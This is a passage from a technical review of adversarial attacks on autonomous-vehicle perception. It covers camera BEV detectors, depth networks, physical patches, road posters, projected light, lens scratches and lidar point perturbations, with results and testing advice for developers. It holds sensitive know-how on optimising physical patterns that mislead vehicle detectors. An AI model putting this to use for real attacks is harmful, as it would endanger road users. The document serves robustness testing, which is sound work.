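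Under continuous attack, the larger BEVFormer scored lower with memory than without it (0.145 against 0.159), while the smaller one scored higher with it (0.159 against 0.132). Both lost a larger share of their normal score when they used memory. A tester should therefore attack consecutive frames, since an attack on one frame can make a detector with memory look safer than it is.

Patches made for one detector also worked against others. Xie and colleagues optimised one patch per detector and pasted it onto objects in unseen scenes. Compared with a random patch, the one made for FCOS3D cut PETR's mAP by 73%, from 0.25 to 0.07. It cut DETR3D's by 25% and BEVFormer's by 22%. A patch made for PGD-Det on nuScenes also lowered the score for the easiest objects on KITTI from 64 to 44. A random patch lowered that score to 54, so about half of the damage came from covering part of the object.

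### Why two studies disagreed about BEV detectors

Xie and colleagues concluded that BEV detectors resist localisation attacks better than monocular ones. However, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations*, concluded that BEV detectors are more vulnerable to adversarial noise. They tested five camera detectors and two camera-lidar detectors on the nuScenes validation set, using ten steps of PGD with perturbation limits from 0.1 to 8. The table compares NDS for the camera detectors in both studies, with Xie's results averaged over attack strengths.

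| Detector | No attack (Zhu) | Full training loss, limit 1 (Zhu) | Classification loss (Xie) | Localisation loss (Xie) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 0.377 | 0.191 | 0.154 | 0.110 |
| BEVDet | 0.372 | 0.068 | 0.081 | 0.124 |
| BEVDepth | 0.404 | 0.070 | 0.134 | 0.163 |
| DETR3D | 0.422 | 0.159 | 0.170 | 0.171 |
| BEVFormer | 0.479 | 0.117 | 0.173 | 0.122 |

FCOS3D, the monocular detector, did best in Zhu's test and worst in Xie's localisation test, probably in large part because the attacks used different losses. Zhu's attack used the detector's full training loss, which normally penalises false boxes in empty space as well as errors on real objects. Xie's two losses count only real objects, so those attacks were not optimised to create false boxes.

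Zhu and colleagues looked inside BEVFormer and found that the attack had changed its image features about as much as DETR3D's, so the difference between the two detectors had to arise later. The attack had also caused strong activity in empty parts of the ground plan, where BEVFormer then reported objects that weren't there. A BEV detector keeps features for the whole area around the vehicle, so an attack can corrupt them in many empty places.

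The studies partly agree when their losses are more similar. Under Xie's classification loss, BEVDet and BEVDepth also scored below FCOS3D, though BEVFormer scored above it. The studies also grouped DETR3D differently. Xie and colleagues counted it as a BEV detector, while Zhu and colleagues did not, because it builds no explicit map of ground features. DETR3D was fairly robust in both studies, so it improved the average of whichever group included it.

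Image resolution also affected the results, but not enough to change Zhu's conclusion. BEVDet and BEVDepth normally work on smaller images than the other detectors. When Zhu and colleagues retrained BEVDepth on images twice as wide and twice as high, its score at a limit of 1 rose from 0.070 to 0.110, still well below FCOS3D's.

The ranking also changed when one patch had to work on many objects. With a fresh patch for every object in every frame, covering 5% of the object, DETR3D scored 0.168 and BEVFormer 0.159. With one patch for each class of object, DETR3D scored 0.295 and BEVFormer 0.359. Zhu and colleagues suggest that BEVFormer's use of earlier frames makes it harder to find a pattern that works everywhere. BEVFormer's per-class result is more relevant to attacks by an outsider, who would need a reusable patch.

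The detectors ranked differently again under ordinary image problems. Under simulated motion blur, BEVDepth scored 0.307 and FCOS3D 0.183, though FCOS3D was far stronger than BEVDepth under PGD attacks. Good results in blur or rain therefore don't show that a detector can withstand an attack.

### Tests since 2025

In recent tests, researchers still mostly attack BEVDet, BEVDet4D and BEVFormer, detectors that date from 2021 and 2022. But they now place a pattern or object in the 3D scene and render it into each camera image, so that its size and angle stay consistent between cameras and over time.

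Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, rendered objects beside vehicles in all 6,019 labelled frames of the nuScenes validation set. BEVDet's mAP was 0.309 on the unaltered scenes, 0.275 with plain grey objects and 0.160 with adversarial ones, so blocking the view accounted for less than a quarter of the total drop. They used many objects at once, however. In another test with a single object at a random place, mAP was 0.300 with a grey object and 0.243 with an adversarial one.

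The *SABER* results also show that, under attack, BEVDet4D and BEVFormer placed many of the cars they still found less accurately. BEVDet4D's average precision for cars fell by 59% when a box within 2 m counted as correct, and by 85% when it had to be within 0.5 m. For BEVFormer, the falls were 48% and 71%. Adding a localisation loss to the classification loss made the attack stronger, lowering BEVDet's mAP from 0.151 to 0.131.

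In *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) tested whether patterns rendered onto the road surface 7 to 10 m from the vehicle could make a detector report a false vehicle. In 2,000 attempts against one version of BEVDet, a false vehicle appeared within 2 m of the pattern 63% of the time, and within 0.5 m 23% of the time. When a picture of a real vehicle was used instead, the rate within 2 m was 30%. Against one version of BEVDet4D, the adversarial pattern was only slightly better than the picture, at 49% against 45%. Without the picture as a control, the whole 49% would have been attributed to the optimisation of the pattern.

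BEVFormer was still a common target in late 2026. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) reports that covering vehicles with a pattern cut BEVFormer's detection score from 0.618 to 0.191. *AdvMTO* (2026) describes a test with 919 placements of an object in 436 scenes. The search in that test also accounts for BEVFormer's memory of earlier frames. All these results are for published research models, so they don't show how a robotaxi company's own detector would perform.

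### How a digital test can mislead

A detector can look safe because the attack used to test it was weak. In Zhu's tests with the single-step attack FGSM, DETR3D's mAP rose from 0.097 at a perturbation limit of 2 to 0.123 at a limit of 8. Raising the limit can't weaken the best possible attack, because smaller changes are still allowed, so the rise shows that FGSM failed to find that attack. Ten steps of PGD brought mAP down to 0.003 at the same limit. The paper's text wrongly gives 6.3% as BEVFormer's mAP under PGD at a limit of 1. The appendix lists that figure under FGSM and gives 1.6% for PGD.

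Transferred attacks, which use patches optimised on a different detector, can also show whether a direct attack was too weak. In Xie's tests, BEVDepth's mAP was 0.238 with a random patch, 0.221 with a patch optimised on BEVDepth itself and 0.113 with one optimised on PGD-Det. An attacker with full access to BEVDepth could have used the PGD-Det patch too, so the small drop in the direct test reflects a poor search, not a robust detector. Running more steps and restarting from different points can improve the search. Xie and colleagues also tried AutoPGD, which adjusts its own step size, and it pushed PETR's mAP below 0.01 in ten steps.

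Averaging scores over attack strengths can hide the worst result. With steps of 0.1, a ten-step attack can move a pixel value by at most 1 from its random starting point, and moving it by the full limit of 5 takes about 50 steps. Xie's averages mix these weak and strong attacks. A detector that resists the weak attacks but fails abruptly under stronger ones can have the same average as one that gets steadily worse. A tester should report the score at every strength and base any safety claim on the strongest attack.

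Frames from the same scene are so alike that the number of scenes is a better guide to sample size than the number of frames. The full nuScenes validation set has 150 scenes, 6,019 labelled frames and about 122,000 objects, according to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026). That is about 40 frames per scene, many of them showing the same cars. If an attack failed in all of ten independent scenes, it could still succeed in up to 26% of similar scenes, at 95% confidence. With 150 scenes, the upper limit would be 2%. Xie and colleagues also took their main unattacked scores from the full validation set and their attacked scores from the mini set, so part of the difference between the scores may come from the choice of scenes.

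Even a score in metres can fail to show displacement. *nuScenes* (2019), the paper that introduced the dataset, sets the translation error for a class to 1 if the detector finds less than 10% of its objects. PETR's reported translation error under AutoPGD was 1.00 m, but its mAP was below 0.01, so this was probably mostly the default value. *AdvMTO* scores each object by the highest confidence of any box of the right class within 1 m of it, or zero if there is none. An object detected 1.5 m from its true position would therefore get the same score as one that was not detected at all. The confidence threshold also affects the results. Wang and colleagues counted even boxes with confidence just above 0.1, some of which a planner might ignore.

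Finally, an outsider couldn't carry out many of these attacks. Nobody can repaint a patch on a moving car for each frame, for example. Testers should therefore record with each result what the attacker would need to know and control. An outsider also can't optimise an attack on the exact scene in which it will be used. But in one daytime test in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), an attack designed to make a vehicle look further away kept 69% of its effect on scenes and vehicles not used to design it.

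## Testing cameras with physical objects and altered lenses

Anyone who attacks a vehicle's cameras from outside has to change the scene or the optics, for example by putting a sticker on a car, leaving an object by the road, projecting light or scratching a lens. Researchers have reported distance errors of 6 to 18 m from such attacks, but the largest figures come from edited or simulated images. In tests with full-size real objects, average errors were about 7 to 10 m, mostly at short range, and all of these tests used research models.

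### What a physical pattern has to survive

A digital attack sets every pixel exactly, but a printed pattern is altered by the printer, the changing light and the camera's lens. A patch covering a ninth of the back of a car would be about 0.56 m across. In the image from a camera with a focal length of 1,250 pixels, it would be 70 pixels wide at 10 m and 14 pixels wide at 50 m, so fine detail disappears with distance. The patch looks narrower from the side. Sun and shade change its colours, and a printer can't reproduce every colour that a screen can show. The pattern also has to work for many frames in a row, because a driving system will probably discard an object that appears in only one or two.

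Attackers deal with this by optimising the pattern over many rendered views at once, the method called expectation over transformation. Wang and colleagues write the goal for their road posters as

δ* = argmax Σₓ Σₜ log p(y* | R(x, δ, t))

Here δ is the pattern, x is a recorded image, t is a position for the pattern in the scene, and R is the image with the pattern rendered at that position. y* is the output the attacker wants, such as a vehicle where there is none, and p is the probability that the detector produces it. In each round, the program picks some scenes and positions, renders the pattern into them, computes the gradient and adjusts the pattern slightly. Changes that help in one view and hurt in another tend to cancel out, while changes that help in most views build up.

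The program can vary anything the attacker expects to vary on the street, including brightness, rotation and weather. Many attacks also penalise sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, which the camera would blur, and penalise each colour by its distance from the nearest printable one.

In *Physical Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation with Optimal Adversarial Patches* (2022), Cheng, Liang and colleagues pasted a car with a patch into street scenes at distances from 7 to 35 m and up to 1 m to either side. Optimising the patch over varied views made the depth error 41% larger than optimising it without them, and the error stayed above 3 m at every distance. It was largest close to the camera, where the patch covers the most pixels.

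### Attacks on depth estimates, 2022 to 2024

Most early physical attacks on distance estimation targeted monocular depth networks, especially Monodepth2 (2019). Cheng and colleagues designed a sticker for the back of a car, disguised as dirt or rust. Earlier patches had mainly changed the estimated depth of the patch itself, but they calculated the loss over the whole car, so the optimisation favoured patterns that changed the estimated depth beyond the sticker.

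With the car 7 m away in edited KITTI images, the patch caused an average error of 16.8 m on Monodepth2, 15.2 m on the related network DepthHints, and 6.3 m on ManyDepth, which uses several frames. On Monodepth2, the error ranged from 3.2 to 15.0 m depending on which ninth of the car's rear the patch covered, and reached 16.8 m when the program chose the region. A tester who tries only one position could therefore easily underestimate the attack.

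The distance error usually quoted for this work, "over 6 m", also holds on a real road. Cheng and colleagues stuck a printed patch on a BMW X1 and followed it at 7 to 10 m along three routes, filming with a phone. Monodepth2's average error was 7.8 m over 1,278 frames, compared with 0.6 m without the patch. If all of that error was in the intended direction, the car seemed roughly twice as far away as it was. That is less than the factor of 2.6 the attacker needed to delay braking by 10 m in the earlier example of a vehicle braking from 50 km/h.

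The researchers then converted the depth maps into artificial point clouds and ran a PointPillars detector on them. It found the car in 91% of frames without the patch and in 5% with it. The attack was meant to make the car appear in the wrong place, but it mostly hid the car because the distorted points no longer looked like one. This is strong evidence that the attack works on a moving vehicle, but the researchers drove each route only once with the patch and once without. They also didn't test a random patch, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from covering part of the car.

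A patch on the back of a car has little effect when the camera sees the car from the side. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation in Autonomous Driving*, therefore covered the whole vehicle with a repeating texture, in an attack called 3D2Fool. They optimised the texture in the driving simulator CARLA over all viewing angles, with simulated rain, fog, glare and shadow. In simulation, it caused an average depth error of 12.8 m in Monodepth2, compared with 3.1 m for a random texture. When they optimised it without simulated weather or random changes to the texture, the error was 7.7 m. Most of the improvement came from randomly rotating, flipping and cropping the texture, which alone raised the error to 11.1 m. Simulated weather alone raised it to 8.2 m.

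3D2Fool's physical result of "over 10 m" comes from a 1:24 model of a Tesla Model Y. In 300 phone photos, the average error was 10.2 m outdoors and 10.7 m indoors, compared with just over 1 m for the model in its normal colours. A 1:24 model at 0.4 m fills the same part of the image as a real car at 9.6 m, so the network estimates distances for a full-size scene, and the errors are on that scale. The test shows that the texture still works when printed and photographed in real light, but not how it would look on several square metres of curved, shiny bodywork in traffic.

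The largest headline error, 18 m, comes from a purely digital test. In *Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) pasted a car with a patch into KITTI scenes and optimised the patch's shape and position as well as its colours. They report the error in metres, although their formula divides it by the true distance, which would make it a ratio. Shape hardly mattered. Optimised rectangles and other quadrilaterals both gave errors of 19.2 m and circles 19.3 m, while a rectangle with a fixed shape and position still gave 16.5 m.

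The choice of loss affected the error much more. The error was 7.3 m when the loss covered only the patch and 17.7 m when it covered only the rest of the car. A tester should therefore attack the estimated position of the whole object, as in the digital tests.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a printed patch on a real car, but only at a distance of 7 m, where the error was just over 7 m. They report that strong light, rain and snow weaken the patch, and that it can hardly change a car's estimated sideways position. Making the car look closer had less effect than making it look farther away. In one digital example, the estimated distance fell only from 6.8 to 5.1 m. When a car is close, its estimated distance can increase much more than it can decrease.

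The fourth attack uses ordinary objects instead of a printed pattern. In *π-Jack* (2024), Zheng, Hu and colleagues placed items such as poles, ladders, bins and clumps of grass beside the road. They had first looked at which parts of an image affected Monodepth2's depth estimates. The estimate for a car depended most on the road and a building next to the car, which fits the earlier finding that depth networks rely on an object's place in the scene. An object whose lines or texture merge with the target's in the image can therefore distort the estimate, even if the two are physically far apart.

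This black-box attack moves a virtual object around the scene, gets a new depth map from the network each time, and keeps the placements that change the target's estimated depth most. In KITTI images with the objects edited in, the average error was 14.8 m. But many of the targets weren't road users, and the median error was smaller for vehicles (11.2 m) than for trees (19.7 m) or buildings (16.6 m). In 200 real scenes on test sites and closed roads, the average error over all targets was 10.1 m.

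The attack also depends on distance. The median error was around 20 m when the object was 5 to 20 m from the camera, but could be as low as 3 m at 40 m. Size mattered little, and a thin pole often caused a larger error than a large bin. To keep the attack working as the vehicle moved, the researchers averaged over five consecutive frames and five lighting conditions. The error then stayed above 10 m two frames away from the intended view, but fell below 4 m without averaging over motion.

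An attacker using this method can't easily choose the direction of the error, because the search rewards any change in depth. In the real scenes, a ladder made one tree appear closer, and a warning sign made another appear further away. A tester should record errors in both directions, since making an object appear too far away delays braking and making it appear too close can cause unnecessary braking.

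### Posters and objects that mislead BEV detectors

Since 2025, more of the work has attacked BEV detectors directly, so the results cover detected boxes and not just depth maps. In the digital tests described earlier, Wang and colleagues' AdvRoad posters, which are placed on the road and look like worn asphalt, created a false vehicle in up to 63% of attempts. To make the posters, the researchers photographed road surfaces from a drone and trained two networks against each other. One generates posters to fool the detector, and the other is trained to distinguish them from real road.

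The disguise makes the attack weaker. An earlier, undisguised poster, which looks nothing like a road, created a false vehicle in 91% of attempts against the same version of BEVDet. The 63% success rate also depends on adapting the poster to each scene. A poster picked at random from the generator worked in only 23% of attempts, compared with 30% for a flat picture of a real vehicle. An attacker could pick the best of many posters, but 63% is too high an estimate for one laid in advance on an unfamiliar road.

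Distance limits a road poster even more than it limits a sticker on a car. For a camera 1.5 m above the road with a focal length of 1,250 pixels, a poster 4 m long is 78 pixels tall in the image when centred 10 m ahead. At 30 m it is only 8 pixels tall, because the camera sees it at a much flatter angle. This may explain why the researchers concentrated on distances of 7 to 10 m.

For the physical test, Wang and colleagues printed a poster on banner fabric and filmed it with their own camera. A BEV detector depends on its camera's geometry, so they also had to train a new detector for that camera.

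| Condition | False vehicle detected | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| In sunlight | 170 of 344 | 49% |
| Partly covered | 92 of 210 | 44% |
| Wrinkled | 103 of 256 | 40% |
| In shade | 78 of 276 | 28% |
| Indoors | 57 of 292 | 20% |

Lighting affected the results more than damage to the poster did. Wrinkles and partial covering usually just moved the false box, which suggests that the misleading features are spread over the whole poster. A pattern that imitates asphalt has subtle colours, so poor printing and dim light weaken it more than they weaken a vivid pattern. The researchers did not test at night or in rain, where they expect posters to work badly. The results also include no comparison with a plain poster or a picture of a car. This comparison matters because a detector trained by a small team for one camera may report more false objects than a commercial one.

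Li and colleagues' *SABER* disrupts the detection of cars by placing a free-standing object next to them, such as a patterned cylinder about 2 m tall, so the attacker never has to touch the target car. Optimising the cylinder's colours had a much larger effect than optimising its shape. In tests that ignored whether other objects blocked the view of the cylinder, BEVDet's mAP was 0.263 with a grey cylinder, 0.252 after optimising only the shape and 0.136 after optimising only the colours.

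The attack still works when the object is a few metres from the car. An object optimised for a gap of 0.5 m reduced mAP to 0.161 at 0.1 m and to 0.184 at 3 m, compared with about 0.28 for a grey object. Better depth training didn't help. GeoBEV, a more recent camera detector that learns depth from lidar data, lost 42% of its mAP when the adversarial object replaced the grey one, the same share as BEVDet.

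Unlike the attacks on depth maps, this one did more harm at long range. Li and colleagues took the vehicles that BEVDet detected with the grey object in place and measured the share that it no longer matched with the adversarial object. A match required an intersection over union of 0.3 between the predicted and true boxes. The share was 37% within 20 m, 78% from 20 to 40 m, and 93% from 40 to 60 m. For a car 4.5 m long, a box that is 2.5 m too far away fails this test, so the counts probably include cars that BEVDet put in the wrong place as well as cars it missed. A fast-moving vehicle has to locate distant cars correctly, so a developer should try to reproduce this result with a real object.

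There is much less physical evidence for *SABER*. The researchers printed a pattern for the cylinder, placed it near parked cars and photographed the scene with one camera on a tripod, turning it to take six views one after another. In the published examples, BEVDet misplaced a car's box, missed a car, detected a nonexistent second one or reported the cylinder as two pedestrians. In one case the error appeared on the side where the cylinder wasn't visible, which can happen because a BEV detector merges all the views. *SABER* gives no success rate or error in metres for these tests, and neither the camera nor the cars were moving. The effect was weaker than in the digital tests, which Li and colleagues attribute mainly to printed colours.

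### Projected light, altered optics and stripes

A projected pattern leaves no trace on an object once the projector is off, but light can only brighten a surface, and sunlight easily overpowers it. Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues (2025), in *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*, tested patterns on a real object instead of using rendered views. They projected a candidate pattern onto the object, photographed it, ran the depth network on the photo, and used the result to choose the next patterns. The search needs only the network's depth map, so the attack is black-box.

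They worked in a one-twelfth-scale model room. A pattern optimised in simulation made half of a locker vanish from the simulated depth map but failed when they projected it, whereas patterns optimised on the real object worked. They also attacked the small version of Depth Anything v2, a much newer network than Monodepth2. The predicted difference in depth between the locker and the wall behind it fell by 69%. They did not report errors in metres.

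That search allowed up to about 54,000 projections onto a stationary object, so nobody could run it on passing traffic. The patterns are also plainly visible. The method is more useful to a developer than to an attacker, because it tests the real camera and the real surface without a simulator. A long laboratory search also produces a harsher test pattern than an outsider could prepare.

Unlike a sticker on another car, which changes size as the vehicle approaches, a scratch on the lens stays in the same place in every image. It is too close to the camera to be in focus, so it spreads light into a streak or haze. The attacker needs to reach the victim's vehicle only once because the scratch travels with it, but the attack then has to work on scenes that the attacker has never seen. In daytime, the attack in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* kept 69% of its effect on new scenes and vehicles,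 which suggests that this is possible.

Stones and careless cleaning also scratch lenses, so a tester can compare an optimised scratch with an ordinary one of the same size to learn about the effects of wear as well as attacks. The test should include headlights at night and a low sun, because scattered light is strongest when a bright source shines into the lens. It should also record whether the vehicle detects that its lens is damaged.

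*Perspective-Shift Attacks Against Optical Perception Sensors*, a 2026 paper from the vehicle security symposium VehicleSec, covers optical attacks on both cameras and lidar. Both sensors rely on an assumption about which direction the light came from. A simple calculation shows how differently they respond if something in front of them bends the light by one degree. In a camera with a focal length of 1,250 pixels, the image shifts by 22 pixels. If it shifts upwards, a car 50 m away seems to touch the road 16 pixels below the horizon instead of 38. A detector that estimates distance from this gap, using a fixed horizon, would put the car at about 119 m. The car's apparent height hardly changes, so a detector that relies on height would still put it at 50 m.

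A lidar would still measure about 50 m, because it times the pulse, but it would place the point 0.9 m to the side or too high. The same disturbance can therefore cause a large distance error in a camera and a small sideways or vertical error in a lidar. A tester who alters the window in front of one sensor should do the same to the other, and record distance errors separately from sideways and vertical ones.

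Researchers at the University of Florida have studied how repeated patterns such as stripes can cause errors in the distances that stereo cameras measure. Evenly spaced stripes look alike, so the software may match a stripe in one image with its neighbour in the other. For cameras 0.54 m apart with the same focal length, an object at 50 m should shift by 13.5 pixels between the two images. If the stripes are 5 pixels apart in the image, matching the wrong one gives a shift of 8.5 or 18.5 pixels, and thus a distance of 79 or 36 m.

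As the vehicle approaches, the shift and the spacing of the stripes grow in proportion, so the same mismatch could persist at every distance. The edges of the striped area still offer a correct match, and good software checks for ambiguous matches. A test should therefore include striped surfaces with visible edges and with hidden edges.

### The published results side by side

The table separates results from edited images, simulations and scale models from those with full-size objects.

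| Attack | Goal | Access needed | Victim model | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on a car, Cheng and colleagues | Displacement | White-box, sticker on the target car | Monodepth2 | Real road, 7–10 m | 7.8 m |
| Whole-car texture, Zheng and colleagues | Displacement | White-box, covering the target car | Monodepth2 | Simulation | 12.8 m |
| | | | | 1:24 model car | 10.2–10.7 m |
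| Patch with optimised shape, Zhao and colleagues | Displacement or hiding | White-box, sticker on the target car | Monodepth2 (digital test) | Edited images | 18–19 m |
| | | | | Real car at 7 m | Over 7 m |
| Ordinary objects, Zheng and colleagues | Displacement, either direction | Depth maps and camera data, object by the road | Monodepth2 | Edited images | 14.8 m |
| | | | | 200 real scenes | 10.1 m |
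| Road poster, Wang and colleagues | Creation | White-box, poster on the road | Three BEV detectors | Edited images | 37–63% success |
| | | | Detector trained for the test camera | Printed poster | 20–49% success |
| Patterned object, Li and colleagues | Hiding, displacement and creation | White-box, object near the target car | BEVDet | Edited images | mAP 0.275 to 0.160 |
| | | | | Real parked cars | Examples only |
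| Projected light, Kusakabe and colleagues | Hiding | Depth maps, projector aimed at the object | Depth Anything v2 (small) | 1:12 model room | 69% of depth difference lost |

The errors in metres are averages over the target's pixels, and most are measured relative to the network's estimate before the attack. They are not errors in the centre of a 3D box. A detector may ignore part of a distorted depth map or, as in Cheng and colleagues' road test, fail to detect the object at all.

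### What carries over to a production vehicle

None of the studies in the table attacked a production driving system. Some of the *π-Jack* tests used the factory-fitted front camera of an Audi Q7, but the depth networks were still public research models. The relevance of the results to a robotaxi therefore depends largely on whether an attack designed on one model works on another.

The evidence on optimised patterns is mostly reassuring, because they usually work less well on networks they were not designed for. Cheng and colleagues' patch for Monodepth2 caused an error of 12.8 m on that network in their transfer test, but only 1.9 m on DepthHints and 0.3 m on ManyDepth. Road posters carried over to some related detectors, but the lowest success rate, between BEVDet and BEVFormer, was only 2.4%, barely above the rate of false matches that Wang and colleagues counted with no poster. The patterned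 cylinder's effect partly carried over. BEVFormer's mAP was 0.340 with a grey cylinder, 0.283 with one designed for BEVDet and 0.165 with one designed for BEVFormer.

Ordinary objects seem to transfer better to other networks. Placements that *π-Jack* optimised on Monodepth2 lost only 2 to 3 m of their effect on DepthHints and ManyDepth. A network from another developer may also judge distance from the lines of the road and nearby buildings, but it is less likely to share a weakness to one particular pattern of colours. However, this result is weak evidence about a commercial model, because Niantic published all three networks and they are closely related. A developer can test its own model at little cost by adding common roadside objects to its recorded scenes and measuring how far the estimated positions of nearby cars shift.

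The network's age also matters. 3D2Fool's texture caused an error of 12.8 m on Monodepth2 but 2.2 m on Robustdepth, a 2023 network trained on simulated bad weather. The attack still worked on Robustdepth, since a random texture caused an error of only 0.2 m, and an average error of 2.2 m could be too much for a fast-moving vehicle with little braking distance to spare. The projected-light result on Depth Anything v2 is another reason not to assume that a newer network is safe.

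The physical attacks most likely to carry over therefore seem to be those that work at short range, in good light, and with either a copy of the model or an object that misleads many models. An attacker could get a copy through theft or a leak, which is another reason for the developer to test with full access to the model. Extra frames, lidar and radar may still correct the error, and whether they do needs a separate test.

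A developer's physical test should use the vehicle's own cameras and current software, because a new camera or a retrained detector can change the result. A sensible order is to optimise a pattern against the detector, check it in edited images, print it, test it on a stationary target, and then drive past or towards it on a closed track. Testing at each stage shows where the attack weakens. For example, when Li and colleagues simplified their cylinder for printing, BEVDet's mAP in the digital test rose only from 0.130 to 0.137, so the simplification was not the main reason the attack had less effect on real cars.

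Each run needs an independent measurement of the true distance, for example from a surveyed position or a reference lidar that the attack doesn't affect. The tester should repeat the run with three controls: no object, a plain object of the same size, and a random pattern in similar colours.

The tester should count whole approaches to an object rather than individual frames, just as a digital test should give more weight to scenes than to frames. For each approach, it helps to plot the size and direction of the error against distance, and to note the longest unbroken period in which the error exceeds what the vehicle can tolerate. Ten consecutive bad frames at ten frames per second leave the planner with a wrong distance for a full second, whereas ten scattered over a minute may have no effect.

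If a pattern fools the detector on screen but not on the track, the tester should find out why before recording a pass. A failure caused by faded ink or the wrong fabric is not evidence that the detector can resist the attack, and an attacker can pay for a better print.

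## Testing lidar detectors

A lidar measures distance directly, so a sticker that makes a car look twice as far away to a camera doesn't have that effect on a lidar. But an attacker can still make lidar points appear or disappear, and the detector that turns points into boxes can fail even when every point is accurate. In published tests, some detectors lost most of their precision on cars after small shifts in the recorded points. Researchers also used a roadside laser to hide a pedestrian from the lidar of a car driving at 60 km/h. The laser attack is the bigger worry because it requires no knowledge of the detector.

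### What timing light settles

A lidar measures distance by timing its pulses, so a given timing error causes the same distance error at any range, whereas a camera's measurement errors cause larger distance errors for objects further away. Light travels 30 cm in a nanosecond and the pulse has to go out and back, so a timing error of one nanosecond moves a point by 15 cm, whether the object is 10 m or 100 m away. A small car nearby and a large car further away can look the same to a camera, but their lidar echoes arrive at different times.

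A lidar measures only the surfaces that face it. When it scans a car from behind, the points lie on the bumper and rear window, so the detector has to infer the car's centre, length and heading from a few dozen points. It also has to decide whether the points belong to a car at all. As in a camera detector, a neural network trained on examples makes all of these inferences.

A tester can attack the network by altering recorded scans, attack the lidar itself with light, or put an unusual object in the scene. In the third test, the lidar measures the object correctly but the network handles its shape badly.

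### Moving, adding and deleting points

Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough recent test of altered scans in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*. They attacked four detectors on nuScenes and Waymo's public dataset. PointPillars and the newer PillarNeSt use pillars, while CenterPoint and the newer FocalFormer3D use voxels.

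Four of the five attacks were white-box. Three shifted, added or deleted points to lower the detector's confidence and the accuracy of its boxes. The fourth suppressed the internal features that contributed most to detection and amplified the others. The black-box attack, LiDAttack, searches by trial and error and keeps the altered points close together to make them less noticeable. The table shows how much average precision on cars each detector lost, as a percentage of its score on unaltered scans.

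| Detector | Shifted | Added | Deleted | Features | Black-box | Shifted (Waymo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint (voxels) | 65.5 | 3.9 | 15.1 | 16.6 | −0.1 | 91.0 |
| FocalFormer3D (voxels) | 38.9 | 7.8 | 20.6 | 17.5 | 0.3 | 88.5 |
| PillarNeSt (pillars) | 20.2 | 32.2 | 24.6 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 18.6 |
| PointPillars (pillars) | 10.0 | 85.4 | 25.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 | 9.4 |

All columns except the last are for nuScenes. Shifting points harmed the voxel detectors far more than the pillar detectors, probably because voxel detectors rely on fine detail in all three dimensions. A pillar detector combines all heights in a column, so a small vertical shift leaves a point in the same column. But the same coarse grouping makes pillar detectors sensitive to added points, which reduced PointPillars' precision by 85.4% and CenterPoint's by only 3.9%. A tester who tried only one of these attacks would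 mistake a vulnerable detector for a robust one. Chandorkar and colleagues chose the attacks so that each detector faced at least one suited to its weaknesses, which is a good rule for any such test.

The newer designs scored much higher than the older ones on unaltered scans but were not consistently more robust. PointPillars had an mAP of only 35.9% on nuScenes, compared with 70.5% for FocalFormer3D, so its small loss under shifting doesn't make it the better detector.

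Detectors did worse on pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists than on cars in most of the tests. On nuScenes, shifting points reduced CenterPoint's precision on these classes by 85.8% and FocalFormer3D's by 81.5%. Most of the errors were missed objects rather than false detections.

Both voxel detectors lost more accuracy to shifted points on Waymo than on nuScenes, even though Waymo's lidar has 64 beams and the one used for nuScenes has 32. The researchers suggest that a denser scan gives the attacker more points to alter. Scoring may also contribute, because Waymo's standard score requires the predicted and true boxes to overlap closely, while nuScenes accepts a predicted centre within a few metres of the true one. Adding or deleting points usually worked less well on objects within 20 m than on more distant ones, but shifting points and the feature attack worked about equally well at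 all distances up to 50 m.

For objects that the detectors still found on nuScenes, the attacks degraded heading estimates more than position or size estimates. When the attack deleted points, FocalFormer3D made relatively few wrong predictions, but its boxes had large heading errors. Under the feature attack, both voxel detectors lost precision but still placed the remaining boxes fairly accurately. A tester should therefore report heading errors alongside errors in metres. These results don't show that large displacements are rare, because they cover only correctly detected objects, and a car displaced by several metres would probably count as missed.

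### What the black-box result means for risk

LiDAttack never reduced any detector's precision by more than 2.6%, even on pedestrians and cyclists. Chandorkar and colleagues conclude that the detectors are robust to black-box attacks, but they tried only one such attack. The result suggests that an attacker without access to the model would struggle to find a subtle change that fools it, though such an attacker could also make obvious changes.

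In *Hi-ALPS* (2025), Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari used cruder changes that also need no access to the model. They tested six detectors trained on KITTI by altering a quarter or half of the points on each detected object, following fixed rules of increasing severity.

| Level | Change to each object's points |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Random points move slightly in random directions |
| 2 | Random points move towards the object's centre |
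| 3 | The outermost points move towards the centre |
| 4 | Points appear or disappear at random |
| 5 | Points appear or disappear near the outer edge |

Level 1 hardly affected any detector. With half of the points altered, mAP fell to about three quarters of its normal value at level 2 and to less than half at level 5. PointRCNN and PV-RCNN were generally the most robust. Both work with individual points, while the other four (Part-A², PointPillars, SECOND and VoxSeT) divide the scan into a grid first. Part-A² had the best mAP on unaltered scans, at 74.0%, but tended to have the highest rates of missed and false objects under attack. Pedestrians were the most vulnerable class because they have the fewest points.

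The levels are unevenly spaced. At level 1, a point could move by at most 1% of the box's diagonal, about 5 cm for a car. At level 2, it could move all the way to the centre. The drop between the two levels may therefore be due as much to the distance as to the direction. With only a quarter of the points altered, some detectors also did better at level 5 than at level 4. The ranking is more useful for comparing detectors than for deciding how much tampering a detector can withstand.

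All of these attacks change the data after the lidar has recorded it. Someone who could do that inside a vehicle could delete a pedestrian from the scan without any optimisation. The white-box results still help a developer compare designs, but the near-zero black-box result doesn't justify rating the risk from outsiders as low, because that risk depends on whether they can change the points from the roadside.

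### Shaped objects on the roof

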